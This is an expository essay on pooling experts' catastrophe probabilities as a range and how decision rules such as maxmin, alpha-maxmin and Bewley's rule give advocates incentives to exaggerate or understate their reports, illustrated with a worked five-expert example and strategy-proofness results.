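# Incentives to exaggerate catastrophe probabilities when experts' views are pooled as a range

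## Pooling expert probabilities as a range and planning for the worst

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into something one decision-maker can act on. The result is usually a single number, such as an average. Some decision theorists prefer to keep the whole spread of expert opinion as a range of probabilities, and a cautious decision-maker can then judge each policy by the worst probability in that range. This lets one expert with an unusually high probability determine which policy is chosen. Experts often care about that choice, so some may have a reason to report a higher probability than they believe.

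Most of the events in question have no comparable past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, use the example of an investor whose project will fail if the globe warms by three or four degrees within about ten years. Past warmings happened under different conditions, and the statistical methods that might correct for this rest on assumptions that not every expert accepts, so the experts disagree and no objective figure can settle the matter. An expert's probability here is a degree of belief. It can be defined as a price, a convention that Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, takes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. An expert whose probability is 3% regards 3 as the fair price, buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The probability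 the expert gives the decision-maker is a report, which may differ from the expert's belief.

Suppose five experts believe the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%, respectively, and all five report what they believe.

The mean of these reports is their sum divided by five, or 1.32%. A decision-maker who trusts some experts more than others can take a weighted mean, called a linear opinion pool, with weights that add up to one. The median is the middle report when they are ranked by size, here 1%. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, treat the median as one of a family of quantile rules, which pick the report at a fixed rank, such as the lowest or the highest. They point out that outliers do not disturb the median as they do the mean. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest at an English fair where around 800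 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1207 pounds and the true weight was 1198. A few wild guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed that median.

Under the range rule, the decision-maker keeps every probability from the lowest report (the lower bound) to the highest (the upper bound). In the example, this is every probability from 0.1% to 3%. For a single event, this interval is the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

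### Why keep the range

A single probability can look more exact than anyone's evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of more than four degrees of warming by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable degree of belief that this will happen, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would be wrong. Crès and colleagues raise the further problem of disagreement, imagining a decision-maker who wonders how she can be sure that one probability is correct when the experts cannot agree on it.

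Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the range as a kind of consensus, in which people who disagree fall back on what they all accept until they investigate further. All five experts in the example accept that the probability is at least 0.1% and at most 3%, but none of them believes it is 1.32%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also find it hard to think of a fairer way to represent a group than to include each opinion and all the compromises between them.

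A decision-maker who averages the experts' probabilities also has to defend her weights. Equal weights are quick to apply, but the experts may disagree about who deserves more. Elkin describes a known procedure for settling such disputes, which he notes can take a long time. Each expert repeatedly replaces their opinion with their own weighted average of everyone's opinions, until the opinions converge. The range needs no weights, and it stays the same if two experts swap opinions.

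Elkin argues for the range mainly by considering how the five experts would bet as a group. If they bet at the mean, they would pay 1.32 for a ticket worth 100 in a catastrophe, which three of them consider too much, and sell the same ticket for 1.32, which the other two consider too little. A group that uses the range pays at most 0.1 and sells for at least 3, and no member objects to either price. It also turns down many bets. Elkin concedes that members may later regret a bet the group did not make, but considers this different from the regret of knowingly accepting a bad price.

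Robert Nau objected that, under methods of this type, the set of probabilities can only grow as more people join, and a better-informed person can't be given more weight. Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that a larger group should expect to have less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, since pooling adds none. Their answer seems right for colleagues starting a joint inquiry. It is less helpful to an official who has to decide this month, because consulting one more person can widen the range but never narrow it.

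### Maxmin

A range does not pick a policy until the decision-maker adds a rule for choosing. The rule that gives the worst case its force is maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short, for which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied the axioms. The decision-maker works out the expected value of each act using whichever probability in her range is least favourable to that act, and then chooses the act with the best of these worst-case values. In symbols, she values an act *f* at

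J(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where C is her set of probabilities, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_p is the expected value under the probability p.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know. A single probability can't explain these choices, because red and black would both have to be less likely than one half in the unknown urn, but a set of probabilities can. Someone who thinks the share of red balls could be anything from 30% to 70%, and who values each bet at its lowest expected payoff, would pay up to $30 for a bet on either colour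 from the unknown urn and up to $50 for a bet on the known urn.

More generally, the theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by maxmin over some set of probabilities. One of the less familiar axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good acts, a form of hedging, be at least as good as either act alone.

To apply the rule to the five experts, suppose the catastrophe would cost 100. The decision-maker can choose inaction, which costs nothing and leaves the risk unchanged, or precaution, which costs 2 and halves the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected cost is 100p for inaction and 2 + 50p for precaution. Precaution therefore has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 4%.

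Both costs rise with p, so the worst case for either act is the upper bound of the range. Both are also linear in p, so the worst case always lies at an end of the range, and a maxmin decision-maker would choose the same act if she considered only the five reports. With honest reports, the upper bound is 3%, where inaction has an expected cost of 3 and precaution 3.5, so she chooses inaction. The mean and median are lower and lead to the same choice.

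### Building the range from several experts

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's choices and leave open how to construct one from expert advice. Crès and colleagues take up that problem. They first consider a decision-maker who applies maxmin to the whole range, and call this "a little extreme". The range doesn't reflect how many experts gave each probability. It runs from 0.1 to 0.4 whether nine experts put an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, or nine put it at 0.1 and one at 0.4.

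Their alternative is for the decision-maker to choose which weightings of the experts she finds acceptable and keep every weighted average they produce. If she accepts only one weighting, she gets an ordinary weighted mean, and if she accepts all of them, she gets the full range. In the running example, she might require that every expert get at least 10% of the weight and let the remaining 50% be divided among them in any way. Her range would then run from 0.71% to 2.16%.

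The weights can also be read as probabilities that each expert is right. The decision-maker is then unsure which expert to trust and applies maxmin to that uncertainty. Crès and colleagues prove that both readings lead to the same valuations, even when the experts themselves hold sets of probabilities and use maxmin. The experts can therefore report only their final valuation of each act.

A condition called expert uncertainty aversion justifies the rule. If every expert values an act at least as highly as the average of their own values for several other acts, the decision-maker must also value it at least as highly as the average of her own values for them. The reverse does not have to hold. Suppose two experts are certain of different outcomes, and for each expert there is a bet that pays 1 if that expert is right. Each expert values one bet at 1 and the other at 0, so the average equals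 a sure payment of one half. A decision-maker who does not know which expert to believe has to allow for a loss on either bet. If she accepts every weighting of the experts, she values each bet at zero and prefers the sure payment.

Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives the same rule in a different way. Hill looks for a method that works for any collection of expert opinions and meets two conditions. The decision-maker's valuation of an act must depend only on the experts' valuations of that act, and whenever all the experts find one act at least as good as another, the decision-maker must too. With at least three possible states of the world, only the Crès, Gilboa and Vieille rule meets both conditions. The five-expert example has only two states, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and in that case other methods also meet them. One is to use the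 midpoint between the lowest and highest reports, which would be 1.55%.

All of this work takes the reports as sincere, and neither Crès and colleagues nor Hill models an expert who chooses what to report. Both papers assume that the experts adopt the decision-maker's utility function, so that everyone agrees on how good or bad each outcome is. Hill makes this assumption to isolate the problem of combining beliefs, because combining people's beliefs and values at once runs into well-known difficulties.

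The assumption of shared values matters in the running example. An expert who believes the probability is 3% and accepts the decision-maker's costs is content with inaction, because 3% is below the 4% threshold. An expert who also believes 3% but puts the cost of the catastrophe at 150 prefers precaution, because halving the risk is then worth 2.25 and precaution costs only 2.

### One expert exaggerates

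Suppose the fifth expert is an advocate, meaning an expert who wants a particular policy and chooses what to report in order to promote it. He still believes the probability is 3%, and the other four still report honestly.

If he reports 4.1%, the upper bound rises to 4.1%. At that probability, the expected cost is 4.1 for inaction and 4.05 for precaution, so the maxmin decision-maker now takes precaution. Any report above 4% has this effect. To get the same result from a decision-maker who uses the mean, he has to push the sum of the five reports above 20%. The other four contribute 3.6%, so he must report more than 16.4%, over five times what he believes. He cannot sway a decision-maker who uses the median by exaggerating, because the median stays at 1% even if he reports 100%.

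| What the decision-maker uses | Value with honest reports | Choice with honest reports | Fifth report that produces precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.32% | Inaction | Above 16.4% |
| Median | 1% | Inaction | None |
| Upper bound (maxmin) | 3% | Inaction | Above 4% |

Adding experts to the panel makes it harder for one of them to move the mean, but no harder to raise the upper bound. With fifty experts, ten at each of the five beliefs, one advocate would have to report 137% to lift the mean to the threshold, which is impossible. A report of 4.1% would still change the maxmin decision. It would also be difficult to challenge, because the honest reports already differ by a factor of thirty and 4.1% is about twice the next highest report in the panel of five. A report of 17% would be more than eight times as high, and people would question it.

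The decision-maker sees only the probability the fifth expert reports, not the one he believes. If he sincerely believed 4.1%, maxmin would lead her to take precautions, as she intended, and a decision-maker who used the median would have ignored a real warning. But if he believes 3%, wants precaution, and knows how she will decide, he has an incentive to report 4.1% instead.

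## Which end of the range decides the policy

Advocates of precaution can exaggerate to raise the top of the range, and advocates of inaction can do the same to lower the bottom. This helps them only if the decision-maker's rule depends on the end they move, and some rules depend on only one end.

### Maxmin and the upper bound

A maxmin decision-maker considers only whether the upper bound exceeds 4%, so an advocate of inaction who believes the probability is 1% changes nothing by reporting zero. No low report can offset a colleague's report of 4.1%. In *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022) similarly interpret the precautionary principle as judging each policy by the most pessimistic expert's opinion.

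Understatement can work only for the expert with the highest belief. Suppose the fifth expert believes the probability is 5% but wants inaction because his own industry would pay for precaution. If he reports 3.9%, the upper bound falls below the threshold and no precaution is taken. This would fail if anyone else reported 5%. Inaction therefore requires every expert to report 4% or less, so a single higher report is enough to bring about precaution.

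### Giving weight to both ends

A less pessimistic decision-maker can also give some weight to the best case. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for doing this when the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. Each option's score is a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest score, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains.

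Hurwicz also had an argument for looking only at the extremes. Suppose a person does not care which state of the world brings which outcome, or whether we describe a state as one possibility or split it into two with the same outcome. Compare an option that gives 0, 0 and 10 in three states with one that gives 10, 10 and 0. If we merge the first two states, the first option gives 0 and 10 and the second gives 10 and 0, so the person must be indifferent between them. An option that gives 0, 10 and something in between ranks between these two, so it must be equally good.

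*How to Decide When Experts Disagree* (1997) applies this reasoning to expert panels. If the experts' beliefs diverge widely enough, the policymaker is close to having no probabilities at all, and a rational decision rule will depend on the extremes of their range, not the midpoint.

In the running example, Hurwicz's original rule oddly favors inaction whatever weights are put on the best and worst outcomes. The best outcome costs 0 under inaction and 2 under precaution. The worst costs 100 under inaction and 102 under precaution, because precaution only halves the risk and the catastrophe may still happen. The rule leaves out the case in which precaution prevents the catastrophe, and it doesn't use the experts' reports.

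A later version applies the weights to expected values, which do depend on the reports. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) traces this extension to Hurwicz as well. Economists call it alpha-maxmin, and Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, define the value of an act *f* as

V(f) = α · min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

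where C is again the set of probabilities and α is a number from 0 to 1. If α is 1, this is maxmin. If α is 0, only the best case counts.

In the running example, the decision-maker acts as if the probability of catastrophe were αU + (1 − α)L, where U is the upper bound of the range and L is the lower bound. She takes precautions when this figure exceeds 4%. If the experts report honestly, it lies between 0.1% and 3%, so she chooses inaction for any α.

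The fifth expert must exaggerate more as α gets smaller. He needs to report more than 5.3% if α is three quarters, more than 7.9% if it is one half, and more than 15.7% if it is one quarter. If α is below about 0.04, even a report of 100% is not enough. When α is one quarter, the rule is about as hard to move as the mean of the five reports. But unlike the mean, and like maxmin, it gets no harder to move as the panel grows.

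Frick and colleagues prove that when α is above one half, the rule leads to the same choices as maxmin applied to a narrower range. This helps explain why a moderate α offers limited protection. With α at three quarters and honest reports, the narrower range runs from 0.825% to 2.275%. Its top still rises by three quarters of a percentage point for every point the advocate adds to the highest report.

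People who have never heard of maxmin may also lean towards the high end. *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) found in survey data on environmental risks that respondents tended to give disproportionate weight to the higher risk assessment, whoever it came from, particularly when experts disagreed. An official who answers to such a public may feel pressure from a high report even if her own rule gives it little weight.

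### The floor at zero

When α is one half, the two bounds count equally, but one camp can move its bound much further than the other. An advocate of inaction can lower the bottom of the range from 0.1% to zero, which takes 0.05 percentage points off the weighted figure. The fifth expert can raise the top from 3% to 100%, which adds 48.5 points. A low report can matter in a close case. If the fifth expert reports 7.95%, the weighted figure is just above 4%, and a colleague can bring it back below by reporting zero. But any report above 8% keeps the figure above 4% even if someone else reports zero. The two camps would have equal influence only if α were about 0.001.

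The imbalance arises because the experts' honest probabilities are small. If they were forecasting a recession and their beliefs ran from 30% to 60%, the low camp could stretch the range down by 30 points and the high camp could stretch it up by 40, so both would be tempted to exaggerate. For a rare catastrophe under this rule, nearly all of the temptation is on the high side.

The floor at zero protects the decision-maker from low reports only because expected cost is proportional to probability. If she took the geometric mean of the two bounds (the square root of their product), a single report of zero would make the result zero, however high the other reports were. Advocates of inaction could then sway the policy more by misreporting than advocates of action could.

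### Bewley's rule and the default

Caution can also mean reluctance to change course. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley proposed a theory in which a person may be unable to rank some pairs of acts. She leaves her status quo, or default, only for an alternative she prefers. In Bewley's *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (2011), a decision-maker with a set of probabilities leaves the default only if the change raises her expected payoff under all of them.

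If inaction is the default, the decision-maker takes precaution only if the lower bound exceeds 4%. In the running example, the advocate of precaution cannot change the decision, even by reporting 100%, because the other four experts' estimates are all below that threshold.

Advocates of inaction are in a much better position. Suppose new evidence alarms the panel, and the five experts now believe 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. They all think precaution is justified, and if they report honestly, the decision-maker takes it. If any one of them reports 3.9% instead, she does not. Bastianello and colleagues describe this as a veto that every expert holds. A small lie is enough to use it, since the expert who believes 5% has to lower his report by just over one percentage point.

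The result reverses if precaution is already in force and the decision-maker is considering whether to drop it. She drops it only if every probability in the range is below 4%, so the upper bound now determines her choice. She would drop it given the original honest reports, but keep it if the fifth expert reported 4.1%. Advocates of precaution can now block the change, and the report they need is the same as under maxmin.

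Whenever the range contains probabilities on both sides of 4%, the default policy stays in place, so each camp has a reason to argue that the policy it prefers is the default. When a chemical is already on sale, one camp can say that the default is to keep selling it, and the other can say that it is to keep untested chemicals off the market. Bewley's theory takes the status quo as given, so it does little to help an official who has to settle this dispute.

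Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, show how much can depend on the choice between maxmin and Bewley's rule. In their model, a decision-maker divides her wealth between consumption today and investments whose later returns depend on an uncertain climate. They vary only the rule, holding fixed the science, the set of probabilities, her attitude to risk and the weight she gives to the future. In their simulation, maxmin favours tackling climate change immediately, while Bewley's rule favours business as usual. Changing the rule makes a much larger difference than changing the assumptions about the utility function, on which economists have concentrated. Chambers and Melkonyan take the set of probabilities as given. If experts with a stake in climate policy supplied it, those who wanted action would gain by widening it under maxmin, and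 those who wanted business as usual would gain by widening it under Bewley's rule.

The low-end veto depends on both the unanimity rule and what the decision-maker does when experts disagree. Bastianello and colleagues discuss a decision-maker who follows the experts when they all agree and uses maxmin when they do not. If one member of the alarmed panel reports 3.9%, the experts no longer agree, but she still takes precaution because maxmin uses the upper bound of 12%.

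In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) propose that a decision-maker pick her rule at random after receiving a forecaster's report, and announce only the odds of each rule beforehand. Their forecaster reports a set of probabilities and earns a share of her payoff. If one probability in the set determines her choice, a forecaster who knows the rule can manipulate her by reporting that probability. Picking the rule at random may work for a forecaster who shares in her gains and losses, but it is unlikely to deter an advocate of precaution from exaggerating, because under all the rules above a higher report sometimes helps him and never hurts him.

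### When precaution carries its own catastrophic risk

So far, precaution has had a fixed cost of 2, but many real precautions are themselves dangerous. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* reports critics' objection that a strong version of the principle would therefore forbid precautionary regulations too. Maxmin avoids this deadlock because it can always compare the worst-case expected costs of two acts. However, when precaution carries a risk, advocates of inaction can exaggerate that risk.

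Suppose that precaution means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to limit warming, and that with probability q this causes a second catastrophe, which also costs 100. The expected cost of inaction is still 100p. The expected cost of precaution is now 2 + 50p + 100q, so precaution has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 4% + 2q.

Suppose the fifth expert sincerely believes that p is 6%, and the panel's honest reports of q run from 0.1% to 0.5%. The decision-maker keeps a separate range for each probability and uses maxmin. In the worst case inaction costs 6 and precaution costs 5.5, so she chooses precaution. If an advocate of inaction reports that q is 1.1%, the worst-case cost of precaution rises to 6.1 and she chooses inaction. An advocate of precaution can respond by reporting that p is 7%, which raises the worst-case costs to 7 for inaction and 6.6 for precaution,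 so she chooses precaution again. Each camp is now overstating the probability of a different danger.

In this example, the escalation favours inaction. Precaution removes only half of the first risk but adds all of the second, so one camp must add two points to p to offset each point the other adds to q. Once somebody reports a q of 48% or more, no reported p is high enough for precaution to be chosen.

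The decision-maker could instead keep each expert's two answers together as a pair. The range is then the convex hull of the pairs, and the worst case for each act is a pair that some expert reported. This makes exaggeration harder, but it gives an advocate of inaction a reason to overstate the very danger that he thinks does not justify precaution. If he reports his honest belief that p is 0.1%, he must claim that q is more than 3.95%. If he instead reports that p is 6%, a q just above 1% is enough. Overstating p does not hurt his case, because someone else has already reported 6%.

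A second risk also strengthens the veto under Bewley's rule. If inaction is the default and the lowest report of p is 5%, as on the alarmed panel, a single report of q above 0.5% blocks precaution.

With more than two outcomes, the probability that decides the policy may be that of an intermediate outcome. Bastianello and colleagues give an example using climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The experts agree that the probability of low sensitivity is one third, but their estimates for medium sensitivity range from one sixth to one half. One policy pays 10 unless sensitivity is medium, and another pays 10 unless it is low. The first has a worst-case expected payoff of 5 and the second a certain expected payoff of about 6.7, so maxmin selects the second. Advocates of the second policy need one expert to put the probability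 of medium sensitivity above one third, and they gain nothing from exaggerating the probability of high sensitivity.

### Recruiting an extreme expert

A camp that can influence who joins the panel may not need anyone to lie, because a new expert can widen the range but never narrow it. In the original example with one risk, adding a sixth expert who sincerely puts the probability at 4.1% is enough to make precaution the policy under maxmin.

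Recruitment takes much more work under other ways of pooling. If the five original reports stay honest, the camp would need six recruits who believe 4.1% to lift the median above 4%, and 135 to lift the mean above it. Three would be enough for the mean if each believed 10%. Under maxmin, the other camp cannot respond by recruiting sceptics, because adding them does not lower the upper bound. It can only try to keep the extreme expert off the panel, so the dispute is likely to shift to who may join.

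Under Bewley's rule, recruiting more experts helps whichever side prefers the default. Singh and colleagues prove that if every probability in a set favours one act over another, so does every probability in any subset. Widening a range can therefore end agreement that one act is better, but can't create it. Advocates of inaction could block precaution on the alarmed panel by finding one person who sincerely puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%.

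Panel size matters even if nobody recruits strategically. Suppose 2% of the experts in a field put the probability of catastrophe above 4%. A random panel of five has about a 10% chance of including one of them, and a panel of fifty has about a 64% chance. A maxmin decision-maker who consults more widely to be fair to everyone therefore becomes much more likely to take precautions, even though opinion in the field hasn't changed.

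The decision-maker can also widen the range by recombining the opinions she already has. Bastianello and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who expects new information may choose a policy that she will regret whatever she learns. They prevent this by adding probabilities that combine one expert's beliefs about what she will learn with another's beliefs about what would follow. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only after a warning sign. One expert gives the sign a 50% chance and the catastrophe a 4% chance if the sign appears, or 2% overall. Another gives the sign a 10% chance and the catastrophe a 30% chance if it appears, or 3% overall. The recombined set includes a 15% chance of catastrophe (50% times 30%), which neither expert believes. An advocate could push the upper bound past 4% by exaggerating one step of the argument while keeping his overall figure modest.

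Not every set-valued method gives a wider range as the panel grows. Basili (2018), in *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion*, asks each expert for an interval and keeps only the part common to all of them. If three experts give 0.1–3%, 1–5% and 2–8%, the result is 2–3%. A fourth expert could narrow this range but not widen it. If a maxmin decision-maker used it, the highest probability considered would be the lowest of the experts' upper limits, and advocates of inaction could lower it by recruiting one sceptic. When the intervals do not all overlap, Basili would have the experts revise them. The five experts in the running example, who each give a single number, would have to provide new estimates.

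The table covers the range rule, with one risk unless stated otherwise.

| Decision rule | Bound that matters | Camp that gains by exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Upper | Advocates of precaution |
| Alpha-maxmin (α between 0 and 1) | Both, but the lower bound has little room to fall when the catastrophe is unlikely | Mostly advocates of precaution |
| Bewley's rule, inaction as default | Lower | Advocates of inaction |
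| Bewley's rule, precaution as default | Upper | Advocates of precaution |
| Maxmin, when precaution has its own catastrophic risk | Upper bound for each risk | Both, each by overstating a different risk |

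## What it means for a median or a range to be strategy-proof

Under given assumptions about people's preferences, economists call a rule strategy-proof if no one ever gains by misreporting. If each expert only wants the pooled number to be close to his own belief, the highest and lowest reports are as strategy-proof as the median. The median's advantage is that one report can't move it far. In the running example, the fifth expert could change the policy by raising the upper bound of the range, while the median stayed at 1% however much he exaggerated.

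### Moulin's theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when voters can rank three or more options in any order, virtually every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards lying. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) showed that other rules can avoid this problem when the options lie along a line, such as probabilities from 0 to 100%, and preferences are single-peaked. This means that each person has one favourite point, the peak, and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction.

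Moulin considered rules that ask each person only for a peak. Suppose such a rule treats everyone alike and never picks a number when another would suit everyone better. Moulin proved that it is strategy-proof exactly when its result can be written as

median(r_1, …, r_n, a_1, …, a_(n−1)),

where r_1 to r_n are the reports of the n people and a_1 to a_(n−1) are numbers fixed in advance. The fixed numbers act as extra ballots, which later writers named phantom voters. A panel of five has four of them. If two are at 0 and two at 100%, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, extends the theorem to any set of at least two numbers, so it also covers experts who must choose from a short list such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

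An accuracy-minded expert wants the pooled number to be as close as possible to his own belief, so his belief is his peak. Under the median, honesty is a dominant strategy for him: no other report serves him better, whatever his colleagues report. To prove this, let b be his belief and m the median when he reports b.

- If m equals b, he already has the result he wants.
- If m is below b, he would like to raise it. His report is already above m, and raising it further leaves the median where it is. Lowering it either changes nothing or brings the median down, further from b.
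- If m is above b, the same argument applies in reverse.

In the running example, the expert who believes 0.5% wants the median to be below 1%. Reporting zero would leave it at 1%, and reporting 2% or more would raise it to 2%.

### The highest and lowest reports

The proof works for any rank, not just the middle one. Dietrich and List show that under every quantile rule, including those that pick the lowest or the highest report, an accuracy-minded expert can't move the result towards his belief by lying. If all five experts report honestly, the highest report is 3%. Four of them consider that too high, but they can't lower it, because the fifth expert's report sets it. The fifth doesn't want to change it, because it matches his belief. In Moulin's formula, the highest report is the median when all four fixed ballots are at 100%, and the lowest is the median when all four are at 0%.

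Because a range has two bounds, the theory also needs an assumption about how experts compare ranges. Klaus and Protopapas (2020), in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, assume that a person judges a range by the points in it he likes best and least. He prefers one range to another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. They prove that a rule that chooses a range using only people's peaks is strategy-proof exactly when each bound follows a formula of Moulin's type, which may give some people more influence than others.

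The range from the lowest to the highest report meets this condition. If everyone is honest, the range already contains the point each expert likes best, which is his own belief. An expert who exaggerates can only add points he likes less, and if the fifth expert reported less than 3%, the range would no longer contain his belief. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci prove in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation of Approximate and Imprecise Judgements* (2025) that strategy-proof rules also exist when each expert reports an interval instead of a single number.

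These results concern one expert acting alone. Klaus and Protopapas give an example in which two people can manipulate a range by cooperating when it stops short of the highest report. Suppose three experts believe 0, 50% and 100%, each dislikes errors equally in both directions, and the range runs from the lowest report to the middle one. If the second expert reports 60%, the range grows from 0–50% to 0–60%. She is no worse off, because her own belief is still in the range and zero is still its worst point for her. The third expert is better off, because the range comes closer to 100%.

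### Rules that blend the two bounds

A decision-maker who reduces the range to one number can lose this protection. With honest reports, the midpoint of the range is 1.55%, which is too low in the view of the expert who believes 2%. If he reports 3.9% instead, the range runs from 0.1% to 3.9% and its midpoint is 2%. He has moved the upper bound further from his own estimate so that the midpoint matches it.

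Klaus and Protopapas give the midpoint of the lowest and highest peaks as an example of a rule that is not strategy-proof. Dietrich and List help explain why it fails by proving that under any non-manipulable rule, the pooled number must stay the same if one more expert adopts it as his own opinion. Suppose the fifth expert, who had reported 3%, comes to agree with the midpoint of 1.55%. If he reported that, the highest report would be 2%, so the midpoint would fall to 1.05%. He would do better to go on reporting 3%, which keeps the midpoint at 1.55%.

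Alpha-maxmin has the same weakness whenever α is strictly between 0 and 1, because the decision-maker then acts on a weighted average of the two bounds. If α is three quarters, honest reports give 2.275%, and the fifth expert can raise this to the 3% he believes by reporting about 3.97%. Experts can manipulate the mean in the same way. The expert who believes 2% can raise the mean to 2% by reporting 5.4%.

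An official who keeps the range to respect every opinion, and then uses its midpoint, gives even disinterested experts a reason to exaggerate. They would have no such reason if she used only the upper bound.

### Experts who care about the policy

Moulin's theorem is about people truthfully reporting the number they would most like to see adopted. For an expert who wants the pooled probability to be accurate, that number is his belief. An advocate who wants it to be as high as possible would most like to see 100% adopted, so under the median or the upper bound he can do no better than report 100%. Both rules are still strategy-proof in Moulin's sense, but the decision-maker learns nothing about what the advocate believes.

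*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2023) defines manipulation without referring to preferences. An expert can manipulate if he disagrees with the pooled probability that results from his honest report and can move it towards his own belief by reporting something else. By this definition, the fifth expert doesn't manipulate maxmin when he reports 4.1%, because he agrees with the upper bound of 3% that results from his honest report, and his false report moves it away from his belief.

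Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, argue that predicting what experts will report requires specifying the decision and what the experts want from it. In their opening example, a society divides its wealth between two possible states of the world according to a pooled probability, and everyone has the same tastes and attitude to risk. Each expert wants the society to invest as if his own probability were correct, so he is in effect accuracy-minded. Such experts have reason to exaggerate if the society averages their reports, but not if it takes the median.

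The choice between precaution and inaction is different, because an expert cares only about whether the pooled number is above or below 4%. Suppose he shares the decision-maker's threshold, meaning that he too would take precaution only if the probability exceeded 4%. Under maxmin, he has no reason to lie:

- If he believes 4% or less, he wants inaction. An honest report does not trigger precaution, and a lower one cannot cancel a colleague's high report.
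- If he believes more than 4%, he wants precaution, and his honest report is enough to bring it about.

Now suppose he believes 3% but would act at 2%, perhaps because he puts the cost of the catastrophe at 200 instead of 100. He wants precaution, but if he reports 3% and nobody else reports more than 4%, the decision-maker chooses inaction. If he reports 4.1% instead, the decision-maker chooses precaution.

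In general, an expert has a reason to exaggerate under maxmin if his belief is above his own threshold but not above the decision-maker's. He has a reason to understate if his belief is above her threshold but not above his own. The incentive to misreport therefore comes from a difference in values. An expert who disagrees with her only about the probability can safely be honest, which is an advantage of maxmin over the mean. If the fifth expert believed 5% and shared her threshold, an honest report would lead her to take precautions under maxmin, but under the mean he would have to report more than 16.4% for the same result.

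The median does not make advocates honest either. Suppose the other four experts report 1%, 2%, 5% and 6%, and the fifth still believes 3% but would act at 2%. If he reports honestly, the median is 3% and the decision-maker chooses inaction. If he reports 4.1%, the median becomes 4.1% and she chooses precaution. Under any quantile rule, some set of reports by the others gives him the same incentive to exaggerate. If every expert is an advocate of this kind, the median amounts to a majority vote on the policy, and maxmin amounts to a vote in which one supporter is enough for precaution.

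Dietrich and List are somewhat reassured that an expert who has an opportunity to manipulate may not use it. To use it, he has to know enough about his colleagues' reports, work out what to say, and be willing to say it. The first two requirements give the midpoint some protection, since the expert who believes the probability is 2% can bring the midpoint to exactly 2% only if he knows the lowest report. Under maxmin, an advocate of precaution needs to know only that the threshold is 4%, so mainly his scruples and the risk to his reputation hold him back.

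### How far one report can move the result

Replacing one of the original honest reports with a false one can raise the upper bound to 100%, but it can move the median no further than the next report on either side. The median therefore stays between 0.5% and 2%, even if the expert in the middle misreports.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. For numbers with no upper limit, the breakdown point is about one half for the median, but only one divided by the number of data points for the mean and the maximum. In a larger sample, someone would therefore have to replace more values to push the median that far, while a single value would still be enough for the maximum.

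Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the mean is harder to move than its breakdown point suggests. If the fifth expert reports 100%, the mean rises only to 20.72%. For the decision in the running example, a more useful measure is how many false reports are needed to push the pooled number above 4%. The table gives this count for the original panel and for a panel of fifty with ten experts holding each of the five beliefs.

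| Pooled number | False reports needed, panel of 5 | False reports needed, panel of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 25 |

(With fifty reports, the median here is halfway between the two middle ones.)

Quantile rules between the median and the maximum protect against exaggeration less than the median does but more than the maximum does. If the decision-maker uses the 45th lowest of fifty reports, six experts can push it to 100%, but it takes 45 to bring it down to zero. For any quantile rule, these two numbers add up to one more than the size of the panel, so a rule that is harder to push up is easier to push down, and the median is equally hard to push either way.

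A decision-maker who expects errors mainly in one direction may prefer an uneven split. Dietrich and List cite a result by Kilinc that when people tend to overestimate or underestimate, a quantile rule with a suitably adjusted rank tracks the truth better than the median. To adjust the rank correctly, she must know how strong the tendency is, which is hard to learn for events that have never happened.

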